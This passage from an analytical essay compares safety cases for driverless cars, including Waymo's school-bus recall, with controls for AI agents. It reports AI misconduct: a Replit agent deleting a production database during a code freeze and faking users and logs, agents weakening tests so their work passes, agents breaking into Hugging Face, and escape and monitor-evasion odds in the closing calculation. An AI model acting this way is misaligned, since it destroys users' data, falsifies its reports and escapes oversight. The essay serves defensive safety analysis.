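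Having a model write the policy saves labour, but the results so far are mixed. AgentSpec also tested rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for the household robots. About 96% of the actions those rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards, whereas the hand-written rules had caught them all. o1 dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better. ceLLMate found that leading models chose the right policy for a task more than 94% of the time. AgentGuardian, another system that Uchibeke describes, learns its policy from records of an agent's past actions. This suits routine work, but the records may contain no example of a new and legitimate task, and they may include harmful actions that nobody noticed.

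When a model writes the policy, part of M again becomes an assumption about that model, as it does when AI drafts a world model. How serious this is depends on what the model sees and who checks its work. A model that writes the policy from the user's request alone, before the agent opens any untrusted document, cannot be misled by instructions in the document. But if the same model writes the policy and then acts under it, a misunderstanding of the request will probably affect both the policy and the actions, and the gate will let the mistaken action through.

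Fixed benchmarks can also overstate how well a defence works, because their attacks were not designed with that defence in mind. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which attacks adapted to eight defences against hidden instructions got past them about half the time. An attacker who can study a policy will likewise look for gaps in it.

In a more demanding experiment, one team would write the policy from a description of the job, and a second team would then choose the tasks and attacks. The experiment would count both legitimate actions refused and forbidden actions allowed. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording violations during a task as well as its final result, and lists the trade-off between trustworthiness and usefulness as an open problem. Running the same agent under several policies, from strict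 to loose, would show how many completed tasks a company gives up for each violation it prevents.

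## What deployed systems and incidents show

Companies that run driverless cars have the most practice in tying a safety claim to an environment. They list the conditions they built a car for, called its operational design domain, and argue that it drives safely in those conditions rather than everywhere. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a domain can include limits on weather, geography and time of day, as well as the presence or absence of certain kinds of road or traffic.

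In the argument E, G, M ⊢ R, the domain belongs to E. Keeping the imaginary car from the earlier example off icy roads would restrict its domain. But the driving system still has to steer, brake and obey traffic law inside the domain, so M includes the large requirement that the system drive safely wherever the listed conditions hold. A narrower domain makes that requirement easier to meet and test, but does not remove it.

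### Writing a domain down and staying inside it

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, wrote a domain in a form that software can check. They followed the international standard ISO 34503, which divides operating conditions into scenery (such as lanes and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and fog) and dynamic elements (such as other vehicles). In their template, a lane must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres wide, so the software rejects a description with a 2-metre lane. A lane's speed limit cannot exceed a maximum set for the whole domain. The direction of travel has no default, so the user has to choose left or right. The software cannot check whether the lanes in a real town match the description, or whether the car can handle them.

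Skoglund and colleagues chose a restrictive definition, which includes only listed conditions, rather than a permissive one, which includes everything except listed exclusions. This is like choosing a list of permitted tools over a list of forbidden ones, and it is safer when someone forgets something. It still leaves gaps because, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out, nobody can enumerate every driving situation that may arise under the listed conditions. For example, a domain that includes city streets on weekday mornings includes school buses, even if nobody thought of them when defining it.

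The car also has to detect when it is about to leave its domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes two kinds of monitor for this. One checks quantities such as position, speed and weather against the written limits. The other checks whether the data reaching a neural network still falls within the ranges and distributions that its developers defined. The two can give different results, since a street may meet every written condition and still look unlike anything in the training images. The paper adds that developers often use machine learning because nobody can fully specify the operating conditions.

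At the edge of the domain, the Commission's regulation allows the car to slow down, ask a remote operator for help, or carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which brings it to a safe stop. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) reviews research that goes further, using the monitor to reduce what the car attempts before its normal driving becomes unsafe.

Regulators now make these descriptions central to approval. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which requires manufacturers to support their claims with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that an earlier draft required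 manufacturers to describe the domain, monitor the cars in service and report safety problems to the authorities. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposed paragraph that would require an amended safety case for cars moving to an area with different traffic laws, even if that area fell within the existing domain.

### Driving on past a stopped school bus

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, claims that its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that two independent analyses support the claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. Averages like these can hide a rule that the cars repeatedly break, especially if breaking it has not yet caused a crash.

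On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and along its other side. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October. In its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA reported that Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week. It considered earlier incidents of this kind very likely.

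NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces the fault to an interaction between two features. Waymo had designed the system to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. This caused no trouble at bus stops until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the system sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November it updated all 3,067 affected cars so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying still.

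The buses and the law had not changed. The cars were almost certainly inside their domain, because they were in normal service and Waymo's remedy changed the software, not where or when they could drive. The domain specified where the cars should be safe, and the failure was in M.

"Never pass a school bus while its stop arm is out" is a safety property in the formal sense, and a gate might have enforced it here. The driving system had already recognised the bus and begun to yield, so a simple rule against moving off could have used the same information. The rule would still depend on a judge to recognise the bus and its signals.

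In a later case, that judge was a person. On 12 January 2026, after the update, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up students and asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, gives this preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The road was dry and the weather clear. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The Waymo car had stopped correctly and moved only after a person gave it false information, so the assumption that failed was that remote assistants answer correctly.

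In November 2026, NHTSA began a review, still open, of whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had occurred after Waymo reported finishing the update. Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

### Changing the domain instead of the driver

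After recording 19 violations, Austin's school district had instead asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). This would have removed more than eight hours of each school day from the domain. The requirement would then have held for buses running at those times without any assumption about the driving software or the remote assistants. Waymo declined, saying its software fixes were sufficient, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports.

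Waymo narrowed its cars' operating domain in response to flooding. On 20 April 2026, one of its unoccupied cars reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water, slowed down and kept going. That day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads where flooding was likely, while it worked on a permanent fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, describes this as a change to the system's "approved scope of operation". The school-bus update, by contrast, did not reach every car until eight weeks after the first event that Waymo linked to the fault.

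A restriction on the domain can therefore take effect before anyone has repaired the model, provided the operator can predict where or when the danger will arise. Floods are only partly predictable, so the April restriction lowered the risk without removing it. School runs follow a timetable, so they are easier to avoid, but avoiding them means losing much more service. If Waymo's cars really have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, taking them off the road for eight hours could also lead to more injuries overall, because passengers would travel in other cars. A school district responsible for the children at the bus stop could still reasonably give more weight to one specific rule than to Waymo's general safety record.

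### Which layer could have stopped an incident

AI agents have no equivalent of a hundred million monitored miles, and the record consists mainly of publicly reported failures. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 52 incidents involving agents and language models, from March 2016 to January 2026, and judged whether controls outside the model could have prevented each one. These controls included permission gates, sandboxes, input and output filters, and monitors that follow an agent's actions over time.

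| Judgement | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A working external layer would have prevented it | 40 | 77% |
| External layers would have reduced the harm | 11 | 21% |
| Mainly a matter of the model's internal goals | 1 | 2% |

The single case in the last row is CICERO, a system that Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy.

A coding agent on the platform Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. It then created 4,000 fake users and false logs. A permission gate that blocked destructive commands during the freeze would have saved the database, whatever commands the agent issued.

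Ng and colleagues treat the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as proof of what caused each incident. They worked from public records, which are weighted towards English-language sources, and they note that one case is disputed. They also acknowledge that controls which rely on a classifier share some of the fragility of trained models.

The last admission is important for interpreting the figure of 40, which counts incidents as preventable if a working layer would have stopped them. The total combines layers whose reliability differs greatly. A gate can refuse a database deletion by checking the command, but an output filter that stops a chatbot from posting abuse has to judge meaning, and Ray's experiments showed how much one added phrase can raise a judge's miss rate. Describing a filter that would have caught a known message is much easier than building one that catches the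 next message. Even with hindsight, and with every layer assumed to work, 12 of the 52 incidents were not fully preventable in this way.

The survey also covered only external controls. Replit's database would have survived if the agent had respected the code freeze, too, so the same incident could count as preventable by better training. Ng and colleagues write that in the cases they describe, training was "either irrelevant or counterproductive", a stronger claim than their coding can support. A fair comparison would code each incident for both kinds of remedy and measure how much legitimate work each remedy blocked, which would require data beyond a collection of failures.

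They also argue that a broken rule produces visible violations that people can fix within hours, whereas a model trained on a flawed reward fails silently. This is often true of a spending limit. But the PocketFlow rule that held because its list was empty would have produced no visible violation, so formal rules can fail silently too.

### Accepting work only with evidence

Ng and colleagues want the software around a model both to block bad actions and to accept a task as finished only when there is machine-checkable evidence of completion. If an agent reports that it has fixed a bug, the software reruns the tests. If the agent writes a legal brief, the software looks up every case cited. Ng and colleagues call such evidence "hard" because accepting it does not depend on trusting the model's own report.

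They examined 32 incidents, one of them disputed, in which a system claimed success although the work was wrong, incomplete or harmful. Thirteen involved invented content, such as the six fictitious court decisions that ChatGPT supplied to a New York lawyer. For each incident they identified the least evidence that would have exposed the false claim:

- in 8 cases, looking up a citation
- in 8 cases, capturing a log
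- in 7 cases, running tests
- in 5 cases, approval by a person
- in 3 cases, checking the state of an outside system
- in 1 case, a screenshot

Evidence of this kind is available only after the action. It could have stopped the lawyer from filing the brief, but in Replit's case it would have shown only that the database had already been deleted. Ng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that preventing a destructive action requires a permission check, a sandbox or human approval beforehand.

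They then compared 12 agent systems using public documentation. Eleven capture the output of tools, nine capture changes to files, and seven keep structured logs. Only two document a check that must succeed before the system accepts the work. One is GitHub Copilot's coding agent, whose changes go through the developers' own automated tests. The other, OSWorld, is a benchmark, so only one of the eleven deployed products documents such a check. Four other systems have a partial check. Most of these systems collect the evidence but leave the user to examine it, though some may do more internally than their vendors publish.

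To protect the evidence from tampering, Ng and colleagues propose a log in which each entry carries a code computed from that entry and the previous code:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the i-th event and H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short code that changes if the data changes. Altering the third entry changes its code and every later one. But an agent that could rewrite the whole log could also recompute all the codes. The log protects the evidence only if the agent cannot write to it directly or somebody keeps a copy of the latest code out of the agent's reach.

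In their worked example, the agent repairs a program and may change files in both the source and test folders. This raises the same difficulty as the delivery records in the purchasing example, because if the gate ran whatever tests it found in the folder, the agent could pass by weakening them. The gate therefore has to run the developers' original tests, and it can compare hashes to confirm that nobody has changed them.

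Passing even the original tests shows only that a change does what those tests check. Ng and colleagues cite a study of a widely used set of coding problems in which 7.8% of the repairs that had looked correct failed the developers' full tests. A change might fix a bug, leak data and still pass ordinary tests of the fix, so their claim that an agent could not produce a valid test run for a change that leaks data is too strong. A sandbox without network access would contain the leak during the repair, but not after the company deployed the code.

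### Controls that exist and controls that somebody uses

Many of the necessary components are already commercially available. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 20 ways to govern AI models while they are in use, and rates 15 of them as having the underlying technology in production at a major provider. The ratings draw on evidence from four vendors. A second person independently rated seven of the 20, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two.

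The top rating means only that the technology exists; it may still be incomplete or easy to defeat. Ansari found that these controls are ready only if the deploying organisation cooperates and the user is not highly capable. None was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Retraining a model can remove its internal safeguards, while controls on the platform around it may survive. This supports placing constraints outside the model, but only where somebody other than the user runs the platform.

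A safety argument for an agent has to identify who will set up and maintain each constraint. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes a vehicle standard that requires manufacturers to define the operational design domain and operators to stay within it. Waymo does both because it develops the driving system and owns the cars. A company that buys access to a model and connects the model to its own files takes on the operator's job, but may not have a clear description of the domain it should stay within.

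### Bad configuration or stronger models?

In each of the following cases, an assumption about the environment of an agent or assistant turned out to be false:

- Replit's users could not rely on the code freeze to protect the database, because the agent still had the power to delete it.
- EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's M365 Copilot, could have leaked data without a click from the victim, so users could not assume that they would have to do something before data leaked. (Researchers found and reported the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it in 2025 and said that it had affected no customers.)
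- Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly tried to delete and recreate part of the company's cloud service before a 13-hour disruption, which the limits on its access should have prevented.
- OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the assumption that an evaluation could not affect another company's systems was false.

Amazon disputes the reports about Kiro and blames misconfigured access controls instead of AI. Both explanations can be true. If the permissions were too broad, a careless employee who had them could have caused the same disruption, and narrowing them would have prevented it without any change to the agent. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly hold that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. On this reading, the incidents were ordinary security failures, and the remedy is to apply existing practice more carefully.

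The other reading is that such assumptions become less reliable as models improve. Whether a test network has a way out doesn't depend on which model is inside. But engineers often believe there is none because nobody has found one yet, and that is weak evidence once the network contains a model that is better at searching. A configuration mistake that was harmless for years can then cause a breach, even though nobody has changed the configuration.

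The same incident can therefore support both readings, because the mistake was avoidable and a weaker agent might never have found it. Saying afterwards that known methods would have worked is also a counterfactual judgement, with the same weaknesses as Ng and colleagues' coding. It identifies the control that was missing in this case, but does not show that engineers would have found every such gap in advance.

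The survey of 52 incidents does not show how much weight each reading deserves. It ends in January 2026, six months before the Hugging Face break-in, and it includes failures such as fabricated citations that required no great ability. It is good evidence that companies have left out basic controls, which favours the first reading for the period it covers. It offers little evidence about capable agents that search for a way around installed controls. Research may have done little to fill this gap. Ng and colleagues estimate, from titles alone, that papers on training outnumber papers on deployment controls by 8 to 12 times at three leading machine-learning conferences, but they note that much of the work on deployment controls appears elsewhere.

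In the case behind Waymo's recall, the company's rule about priority vehicles had been harmless until a new release changed the predictions that fed into it. Engineers who replace a model therefore need to go through the safety argument again, including the parts about an environment that has not changed. For an agent, they need to check which entries in E held only because the previous model could not make them false or had no reason to.

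After the break-in, in September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which asks for alignment training, containment and monitoring together. An invented calculation shows both the appeal of combining them and the difficulty. Suppose a model tries to leave its test environment in 5% of runs, finds a usable flaw in 2% of those attempts, and escapes the monitor's notice 10% of the time. If these chances are independent,

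0.05 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0001

or one unnoticed escape in 10,000 runs. But a model that tries to leave may also hide what it is doing. If the monitor then misses every escape, the figure rises to 1 in 1,000. If a more capable successor finds a flaw in 20% of its attempts instead of 2%, it rises to 1 in 100, although nobody has changed the containment or the monitor.
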